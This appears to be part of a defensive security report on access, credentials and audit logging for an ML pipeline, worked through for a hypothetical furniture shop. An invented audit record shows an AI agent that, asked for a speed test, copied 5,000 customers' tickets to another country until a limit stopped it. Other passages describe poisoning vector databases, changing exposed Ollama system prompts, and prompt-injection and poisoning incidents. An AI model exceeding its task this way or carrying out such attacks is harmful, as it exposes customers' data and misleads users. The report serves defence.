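On AWS, 54% of organisations now use only keyless logins, up from 37% in 2024. But elsewhere in AWS, among users with permanent keys, the share whose key is more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

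Default settings seem to explain much of the difference in how many organisations have long-lived keys on Azure and Bedrock. Azure creates these keys with each new AI resource, and 97% of organisations leave them active. On Bedrock, a customer has to create such a key deliberately, and only 17% of organisations use one. A gap this large is unlikely to come only from Azure's customers being more careless.

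Surveys of practitioners add little about access reviews for machine-learning components specifically. The closest figure is from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Orca Security quotes it as finding that 92% of organisations failed to replace machine credentials within 90 days. That limit is much stricter than the card industry's suggestion to change service account passwords at least once a year, so a company could be among the 92% and still follow that suggestion.

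### Keys in public places

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. About 113,000 were keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GitHub tries to block commits that contain secrets, but GitGuardian says that keys from newer AI vendors are much more likely to get through.

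The total doesn't measure how many of those keys worked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes the same point about GitGuardian's count for the previous year, which it calls "a vendor measurement, not a census". Such a count depends on what the detector recognises, how it treats duplicates and whether anyone tests the keys.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and other university researchers (2026) did test the keys they found. They searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites, as crawled in September 2025, for keys to 14 services, then checked with each service whether the keys were valid, using requests that changed nothing. They confirmed 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI, which appeared on 256 websites. Only 18% of the strings that looked like OpenAI keys worked. That rate can't be assumed to hold for GitGuardian's total,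 because the two groups searched different places with different tools.

Most of the keys were in JavaScript, and 62% of those were in bundles, the files that a build tool assembles from many smaller ones. Often the build process, rather than a developer, had put the key into the published code. A company that scans only its source code would miss these keys.

Demir and colleagues also found that the 119 working GitHub tokens could together write to 9,720 repositories, and that 20 of the tokens could modify CI/CD workflows. Anyone who visited a web page exposing one of those 20 could therefore have changed what a company's runner executes.

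Exposed keys stayed online for 12 months on average. After the researchers emailed the website owners, exposures fell by half within two weeks, but working keys fell by only about 26%. Many owners had removed the key from the page without revoking it, which doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it. LiteLLM made the same mistake with the master key that let attackers in last October.

### Databases and servers open to the internet

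In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) surveyed instances of Chroma, an open-source vector database. Anyone on the internet could connect to 1,170 of them, and 406 of those returned data without a login. Chroma doesn't require a login unless the operator turns that setting on, so the other two-thirds either had it turned on or were empty.

Most of the 406 were experiments that held little of interest. A few held real material, including one that appeared to belong to an e-commerce service and was full of customer support chats. UpGuard also used its own demonstration database to show that an outsider could delete correct documents and replace others with text that sends users to an attacker's website.

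In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro reported a later, higher count of 2,500 exposed Chroma servers, identified between September and mid-December 2025. Their count covers more than three months and came from a different search, so it doesn't establish that exposure doubled. They don't say how many of the servers lacked a login. They used a language model to sort a sample of the documents, which seemed to include personal and corporate data, but advised readers to take the results "with a large pinch of salt".

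Scans like these cover only systems exposed to the internet. Orca Security found vector databases at 64% of its customers that use AI, and customers running document search had nearly four different ones on average. Most of these databases are presumably on private networks, where external scans can't measure how many are open to every employee.

The most telling example for the furniture shop is a single case rather than a count. Orca Security's *Vector Database Security Risks* describes an open vector database built from a company's support tickets. Customers had put passwords in the tickets, and the researchers showed that some still worked by logging in to other companies' systems with them.

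There is less evidence about exposed training systems and prompts. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes MLflow servers that leak entire training pipelines but gives no count. Intruder, another security company, found more than 90 exposed instances on which an attacker could change an AI workflow or poison its responses. Girnus and colleagues confirmed over 113,000 reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models, and say that many such servers let a stranger change the system prompt. Many of the 113,000 probably belong to hobbyists, so the count is weak evidence about companies with live products.

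The number of internet-visible servers running LiteLLM, an AI gateway, rose by 97% in nine months, according to Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026). A visible gateway may require a login, but attackers have been exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM that works without one.

### What the platforms log by default

The vendors' headline figures cover permissions, keys and exposure, but not how many companies log reads of their training data. The platforms' default settings offer indirect evidence of this, since the figures above suggest that many companies never change a default.

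| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a fine-tuning job | On by default | Probably on by default, as an administrative change | Changes to the workspace are on; details of jobs may need diagnostic logs | Keeps a history of runs, which is not an audit log |
| Reading training data | Off until the customer logs data events for the bucket | Off for storage buckets, on for BigQuery | Off until the customer turns on storage logs | Depends on the storage underneath |
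| Editing a prompt | On by default for prompts kept in Bedrock | Depends on where the prompt is stored | Depends on where the prompt is stored | Keeps each version; its guide to roles describes no audit log |
| Calling an embedding model | The call is on by default in Bedrock; the text is off | Off until the customer turns on data access logs | Off until the customer turns on diagnostic logs | Not an audit function |
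| How long the platform keeps entries | 90 days, unless the customer stores them elsewhere | 400 days for administrative changes, 30 days for most data access | 90 days for management events; the customer chooses for the rest | As long as the operator keeps the database |

These defaults are long-standing, but providers revise them and administrators can override most of them, so a company should check its own account.

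The second row matters most. All three clouds leave reads of ordinary storage out of the log, mainly because there are so many. If the shop kept each ticket in its own file, a fine-tuning job that read 100,000 tickets would produce 100,000 log entries every month. If all the tickets were in one file, the job would produce a handful of entries, but none would show which customers' tickets someone was looking for.

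Google always logs reads of BigQuery tables, but by default it doesn't log reads of files in storage buckets. If the shop keeps its tickets in BigQuery and exports them to a bucket for fine-tuning, Google won't log reads of the exported copy, which contains the same names and complaints, unless the shop changes that default.

Many databases don't log reads by default either, so that contrast can be overstated. PostgreSQL, one of the most widely used, doesn't log ordinary queries unless an administrator enables it. Companies with card data turn on such logging because the card industry's standard requires it. No equivalent rule covers a bucket of support tickets without card numbers, so someone has to think to turn on read logging for it.

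Whether an edit to a prompt is logged also depends on where the prompt is stored. If the shop kept its prompt as a text file in a bucket, changing it would be a write to the bucket's contents, which none of the three clouds logs by default. The hosted prompt registries keep better histories, though several sell the audit log only on their most expensive plan.

The card standard requires logs to be kept for twelve months. Google's 400 days for administrative changes would be enough, but its 30 days for data access would not, and neither would the 90 days on AWS and Azure. Demir and colleagues found that keys stay exposed for a year on average. A company that discovers an exposed cloud key after a year but has only 90 days of logs can check just the last quarter of that year for misuse.

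A log also can't show who read a database unless the database requires a login. An open Chroma database doesn't require one, so its operator has, at best, a list of IP addresses.

### The typical gaps, from best measured to least

1. Long-lived and shared keys. Datadog's figures for runners are the strongest measurement, since they come from real logins at thousands of organisations: 46% on AWS, 78% on Google Cloud and 95% on Azure still use long-lived keys. They don't show how many people or programs share each key. The evidence for sharing is cases, such as the owner's token that LiteLLM gave to its AI agents.

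2. Broad job identities. The estimates run from 6.3% to 77%, depending on the platform and on what counts as too broad. Tenable's 18% is probably the closest to the shop's situation, because it covers roles that an AI service can actually assume.

3. Forgotten copies of training data and vectors. UpGuard's 406 open databases are a real count, but only of one product and only on the public internet. The many inactive SageMaker roles suggest abandoned projects whose data may still be lying around. Tenable counted the roles, though, and not the data.

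4. Unlogged reads. This gap rests on the platforms' default settings. How many companies leave those settings alone is a guess, although their record with other defaults isn't encouraging.

5. Prompt edits outside review. This one rests on cases alone, chiefly the two edits to Grok's prompt and the prompts that CodeWall said it could have rewritten at McKinsey. It comes last because nobody has counted such edits, and they could easily be more common than anything else on the list.

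## Access and audit controls that would close the gaps

Standards bodies, government agencies and research institutes largely agree that organisations should close these gaps by limiting what each account can do, recording changes, and checking where models and data came from. Their published advice is based on expert judgement, and researchers have seldom tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents.

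### What official guidance covers

ETSI, RAND and the US standards institute NIST give advice on fine-tuning. NIST's advice is in two drafts. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) adapts a general security framework to AI, and NIST (2026) outlines which controls in its catalogue suit predictive AI, such as models that forecast machine failures or screen job applications.

| Guidance | Fine-tuning | Prompts | Embeddings |
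|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Separate environments, least privilege and an audit trail, all required | Audit trail required; log of system prompt changes only recommended | Not mentioned |
| RAND, development phase | Isolated environments, role-based access, monitoring for odd training results | Storage not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST, outline for predictive AI | An unshared identity for each training pipeline, limited to specific datasets | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
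| NIST, draft profile | Version control for training data and settings | Versioning, for AI used in cyber defence | Warns that search by meaning is hard to control |

The furniture shop would find plenty of advice on fine-tuning, less on prompts and very little on embeddings. ETSI requires organisations to identify ways to secure their "training and processing pipelines", which would include an embedding generator, but the shop would have to work out the details itself.

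NIST's draft profile comes closest to dealing with the vector database. It contrasts SQL queries, which let a company tightly control what records a service returns, with searches by meaning, which give the company less control. NIST also considers a model to be as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can read while running. By that rule, the shop's adapter needs the same protection as the ticket archive.

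OpenSSF concentrates on classic machine learning, such as spam filters, and is most useful on signing and provenance. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies, covers data used to train and operate AI systems. It recommends digitally signing trusted versions of the data and recording where the data came from. It also includes access controls and encryption, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

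NIST plans a separate set of controls for generative AI, which would suit the shop's assistant better. It aimed to publish the first full draft in the series by June 2026, but in late October the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. (NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) NIST was also still reviewing comments on the draft profile, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*.

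These documents are weak evidence of what works because of how they were produced. ETSI's standard went through a three-month approval procedure, which shows only that national standards bodies accepted it. NIST compiled its outline by matching known attacks on AI to its existing controls, a method that doesn't measure how much each control helps. The candidates include automatic voltage controls for power equipment, which wouldn't have helped xAI or McKinsey.

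*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a rare attempt to test such advice. It applies a security framework to a pedestrian-detection system and reports trade-offs between security and performance. One case study can't establish how well the framework would work elsewhere. The framework also defines eight roles with security duties, which is probably more than the number of people the shop has working on machine learning.

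### What an audit record should contain

The card industry's six fields can leave out the person who asked for a change and the person who approved it. The shop could keep those six and extend the record as follows:

- **Actor:** the account that carried out the action.
- **Delegating person:** whoever asked for the work, with the wording of the request. For a scheduled job, this is the person responsible for the schedule.
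- **Approval:** who approved the action, when, and which exact version they saw.
- **Resource and version:** the prompt, adapter or dataset involved.
- **Content hash before and after:** a checksum of the contents, to reveal any alteration.
- **Job identity:** the particular run and the credential it used.
- **Data location:** where the data came from and where it went.
- **Result:** success or failure, and how much the job read or changed.

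The three invented records below cover a scheduled fine-tuning job, the release of a corrected returns prompt, and an AI agent's attempt to copy the vector database. Real hashes are much longer.

| Field | Fine-tuning job | Label change | Bulk embedding export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and origin | 1 December 2026, 02:00 UTC; pipeline network | 3 December 2026, 14:05 UTC; office network | 4 December 2026, 22:40 UTC; cloud workstation |
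| Actor | Runner's service account | Prompt-release service | Agent account "search-test" |
| Delegating person | Priya Nair, owner of the monthly schedule | Ana Moreau: "Release the mattress correction" | Daniel Cho: "Compare search speed on a copy" |
| Approval | Tom Berg, 27 November, for job configuration a41f | Tom Berg, 3 December, for prompt 7be1 | None |
| Resource and version | Support adapter, version 11 to 12 | Production label of the returns prompt, version 7 to 8 | Ticket passages and embeddings, copy of 4 December |
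| Content hash before and after | 9c2e, 51d7 | 3fa0, 7be1 | c815, unchanged |
| Job identity | Fine-tuning run 24; credential expired at 06:00 | Release run 96; credential expired at 14:20 | Agent run 311; credential revoked at 22:41 |
| Data location | Ticket export e07b to model store, both in the EU | Prompt registry in the EU | Vector database in the EU to a test bucket in the US |
| Result | Success: read 100,000 tickets; adapter stored but not live | Success: all servers using version 8 by 14:08 | Stopped at the limit: copied 5,000 of 600,000 passages; alert sent |

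The last row has to include quantities. If it recorded the export only as "failed", an investigator might assume that nothing had left the database, when 5,000 customers' tickets had. Daniel Cho's request also matters because he asked for a speed test and may not have realised that the agent would send customer data to another country.

For the fine-tuning job, hash e07b identifies the export file but not the tickets in it. The export program should therefore save a list of ticket numbers with each file. If someone steals the file, the shop can use the list to find the customers it needs to warn. Saving the list uses far fewer resources than logging 100,000 separate reads.

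The prompt's hash should cover its settings as well as its wording. Otherwise, someone could change the address of the model server without changing the hash.

Detailed logs can become another store of sensitive text. Recording hashes of prompts instead of their text avoids most of this risk, because the prompts stay in the registry under its own access rules. The shop must then keep old prompt versions for as long as it keeps the log, since nobody can turn a hash back into a prompt. The shop shouldn't log the hash of each customer's question, because hashes give little protection to short, predictable texts. A thief can hash likely guesses and compare. Requests to agents may contain customers' names too, so few people should be able to read the log.

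No single system in the shop's pipeline would record all of this. The cloud platform records which account acted, and the approval system records who agreed. The shop would have to combine their entries by run number and send them promptly to a separate cloud account. Pipeline administrators should not be able to delete anything there, because the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October deleted the records of several runs.

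### Credentials for one run and one job

Most of the keys that thieves took from runners were useful because they kept working after the run ended. The shop can avoid storing such keys on its runner by having the cloud issue a new credential for each run:

1. When the monthly run starts, the pipeline service gives the runner a signed statement that identifies the repository, the branch and the run.
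2. The runner presents the statement to the cloud platform.
3. The platform checks it against a rule, for example that only the main branch of the shop's repository may start a fine-tuning job.
4. The platform issues a credential that expires when the job should have finished.

A thief who copies this credential can use it for hours instead of years, but that may still be long enough to copy the ticket archive. An attacker who controls the runner can also get a new credential on every run, so the shop has to limit what each credential allows.

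NIST suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, models and computing resources. In the shop, the fine-tuning job could read this month's ticket export and add a new adapter, but couldn't overwrite an old one. The runner could start that job but couldn't read the tickets. The embedding generator would become three separate jobs, for the help articles, the wiki and the resolved tickets, so that someone who took over the wiki job couldn't read the tickets.

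When the shop reviews access to the ticket archive, it still has to include everyone who can change the fine-tuning job's code or the files it loads.

Separate identities create more accounts to manage, and companies already fail to delete many old ones. The shop could reduce this problem by defining each identity in the same file as its job, so that deleting the job also deletes the account.

### A second person for the production label

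The registries described earlier have no setting that stops authors from releasing their own prompts, so the shop would have to build that control itself. It could revoke every manager's right to move the production label and give that right to a small release service. A manager asks the service to release version 8, and a colleague reads that version and approves it. The service checks that the requester and the approver are different people and that the hash hasn't changed since the approval. It then runs the tests and moves the label.

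The live application should also check the approval. The release service can sign each approved prompt, and the application can refuse any prompt without a valid signature. If an attacker then changed a prompt directly in the registry's database, the application would reject it and keep using the last approved version. At McKinsey, this would have protected the prompts even if the injection flaw remained, provided the attacker couldn't also access the signing key.

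A prompt change should need a second person's approval only when it is about to reach customers. People who work on prompts may object that approvals slow them down, so drafts and test environments, where a manager may try thirty wordings in an afternoon, should be exempt. In an emergency, one manager should be able to restore the previous approved version without waiting, with an alert sent to the others. This exception shouldn't cover older versions, because a prompt approved two years ago might promise refunds the shop no longer gives.

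Administrators can turn off the rules, as the attacker on LiteLLM did with the owner's token. The shop can't remove this power completely, because somebody has to repair the release service when it breaks. But it can require a second administrator to sign off on any change to the approval rule, and send an alert as soon as anyone changes it. If the log is in an account that neither administrator controls, someone who bypasses the rule will also have trouble hiding what they did.

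Two approvals also don't help if an attacker has both people's credentials, so each approver should need a physical security key as well.

### What a signature proves

The pipeline signs an adapter by hashing it and combining the hash with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the adapter hasn't changed since signing and that the signer had the private key.

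The signature doesn't prove that the adapter is safe. If somebody poisoned the training data, the pipeline will still sign the poisoned adapter. The signature also doesn't prove that an authorized person used the key, or that the adapter is the newest version. An attacker could put back an old adapter with a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid.

A signed provenance record for adapter 12 would list the base model, the ticket export, the job's code and settings, and the identity that ran the job. OpenSSF recommends the SLSA framework for such records, which let a team trace where and how a model was built if it later misbehaves. A service separate from the training machine should write the record, because an attacker who controls that machine might be able to make the record list the wrong ticket export.

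OpenSSF also warns that signing works only if somebody verifies the signatures and checks that they come from appropriate sources. The machine serving the shop's assistant must therefore reject any adapter without a valid signature from the fine-tuning pipeline. It should also compare the provenance record with a short list of permitted repositories and base models. This automated check would reliably catch a lookalike name such as the one in LiteLLM's October release.

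ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. A hash can detect a damaged download, but it gives less protection against an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash, so the shop should sign its adapters and prompts.

### Alerts on unusual reads

NIST recommends using monitoring tools to track interactions with all datasets used to develop a model. Someone must then decide which interactions are suspicious, based on the account involved.

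For the embedding generator, signs of trouble include a read outside the scheduled hours, a connection from an unfamiliar address, or data going somewhere other than the vector database. An alert based on volume would be useless because the generator's jobs read so much every night. The fine-tuning job runs once a month, so any read without a matching run in the pipeline's records should raise an alert.

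Misuse of the application's account is harder to spot because the application searches the vector database all day. But it makes only one search per customer question, so if the account made 40,000 searches on a day when customers asked 8,000 questions, something else was probably using it.

The shop can limit how many passages each person or agent may read per day. If the limit were 5,000, an attacker who stayed just under it would need about 120 days to copy all 600,000 ticket passages. A second limit on the 30-day total would catch this earlier. An attacker who wanted only one customer's tickets would stay under both limits, and the log would help only after someone had a reason to check it.

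Companies that already get too many alerts may not read these, so they should probably start with two or three that rarely go off by mistake, such as alerts for a change to the approval rule or a read attributed to a job that isn't running.

### How the design handles three earlier cases

The design would probably have prevented the February edit to Grok's prompt, because the employee would have needed a colleague's approval to release it. A colleague who shared the employee's view might still have approved it. Whether the design would have prevented the May edit depends on how the person bypassed xAI's review, which the company hasn't disclosed. If the person only had permission to change the live prompt, the signature check would have stopped the edit. If the person was an administrator who could also turn off that check, the design would have detected the change and recorded the account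 responsible.

The shop could prevent Unit 42's first attack, the job escalation on Vertex AI, by letting only its runner create training jobs, using reviewed code. Restricting the permissions of the shop's own identities would not be enough, because Google supplied the job's identity. If developers could still create custom jobs, the shop could detect the theft by matching its logs of bucket and table reads to the job running at the time. The design would have missed the second attack, the theft of other teams' adapters, because the shop can't log reads in a project that Google owns.

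Which control helps against a poisoned dataset depends on the account used to add the bad rows. Least privilege would stop an intruder using a marketing account, since that account has no reason to write to the training storage. If the intruder used an account that is allowed to write there, an alert or a change in the export's hash could reveal the edit.

The design would miss a support agent who wrote 50 harmful replies during normal work, because every record would be genuine. It would also miss poisoned data in a purchased dataset, because the signature would prove only that the dataset came from the supplier.

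RAND recommends watching the training loss, a measure of the model's errors during training, for signs of poisoning. This might have helped at ByteDance, where the alleged tampering made training fail. It would be much less likely to reveal 50 bad rows among 100,000, because they would hardly affect the average loss.

ETSI says that discovery of poisoned public data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)" and requires developers to document where they got the data. The shop's records would be most useful after such a discovery. OpenSSF describes a tool called GUAC that can help find every model trained on a bad source, so the shop would know which adapters to withdraw and retrain.

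### Controls in proportion to the damage

ETSI lets operators consider a control's cost and their tolerance for risk, so the shop doesn't need the full design everywhere. Setting tiers by action makes more sense than setting them by component, because reading the embeddings of public help articles is harmless but replacing them could mislead customers.

| Tier | Actions | Controls |
|---|---|---|
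| 1. Little harm beyond lost work | Drafting prompts; training test adapters on invented tickets; reading public help articles or their embeddings | Personal logins and version history |
| 2. Could change what customers are told | Moving the production label; putting an adapter live; writing to the vector database | Tier 1, plus a second approval or a reviewed job, signatures, a record of every change, and alerts when someone changes the rules |
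| 3. Could expose customer data or give access to other systems | Reading tickets or their embeddings; fine-tuning on tickets; changing the model server's address | Tier 2, plus credentials for each run, read logs, alerts on unusual reads, and twelve months of logs |

ETSI gives no prices, and cloud providers charge for logs in different ways, but the shop can still estimate the work. If it releases 20 prompt changes a month and a colleague spends 15 minutes approving each, approvals take five hours a month. Reading alerts for ten minutes each working day adds almost four hours. Building the release service would probably take more work than several months of approvals and alert reading combined.

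The cost of read logs depends mostly on how much the jobs read. If the embedding generator reread 600,000 tickets every night, it would produce 18 million log entries a month, or about 18 gigabytes at one kilobyte per entry. Reading only the 100,000 new tickets that arrive each month would reduce that to 100,000 entries, or about 0.1 gigabytes. The shop should therefore change the generator to read only new tickets before deciding that read logs are too expensive.

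The shop could also reduce the number of actions in tier 3. RAND recommends removing or replacing personal details before training and using no more data than necessary. If the ticket export no longer contained names, addresses or passwords, a stolen copy would do much less harm. The export program would still have to read the original tickets, so its access would stay in tier 3.
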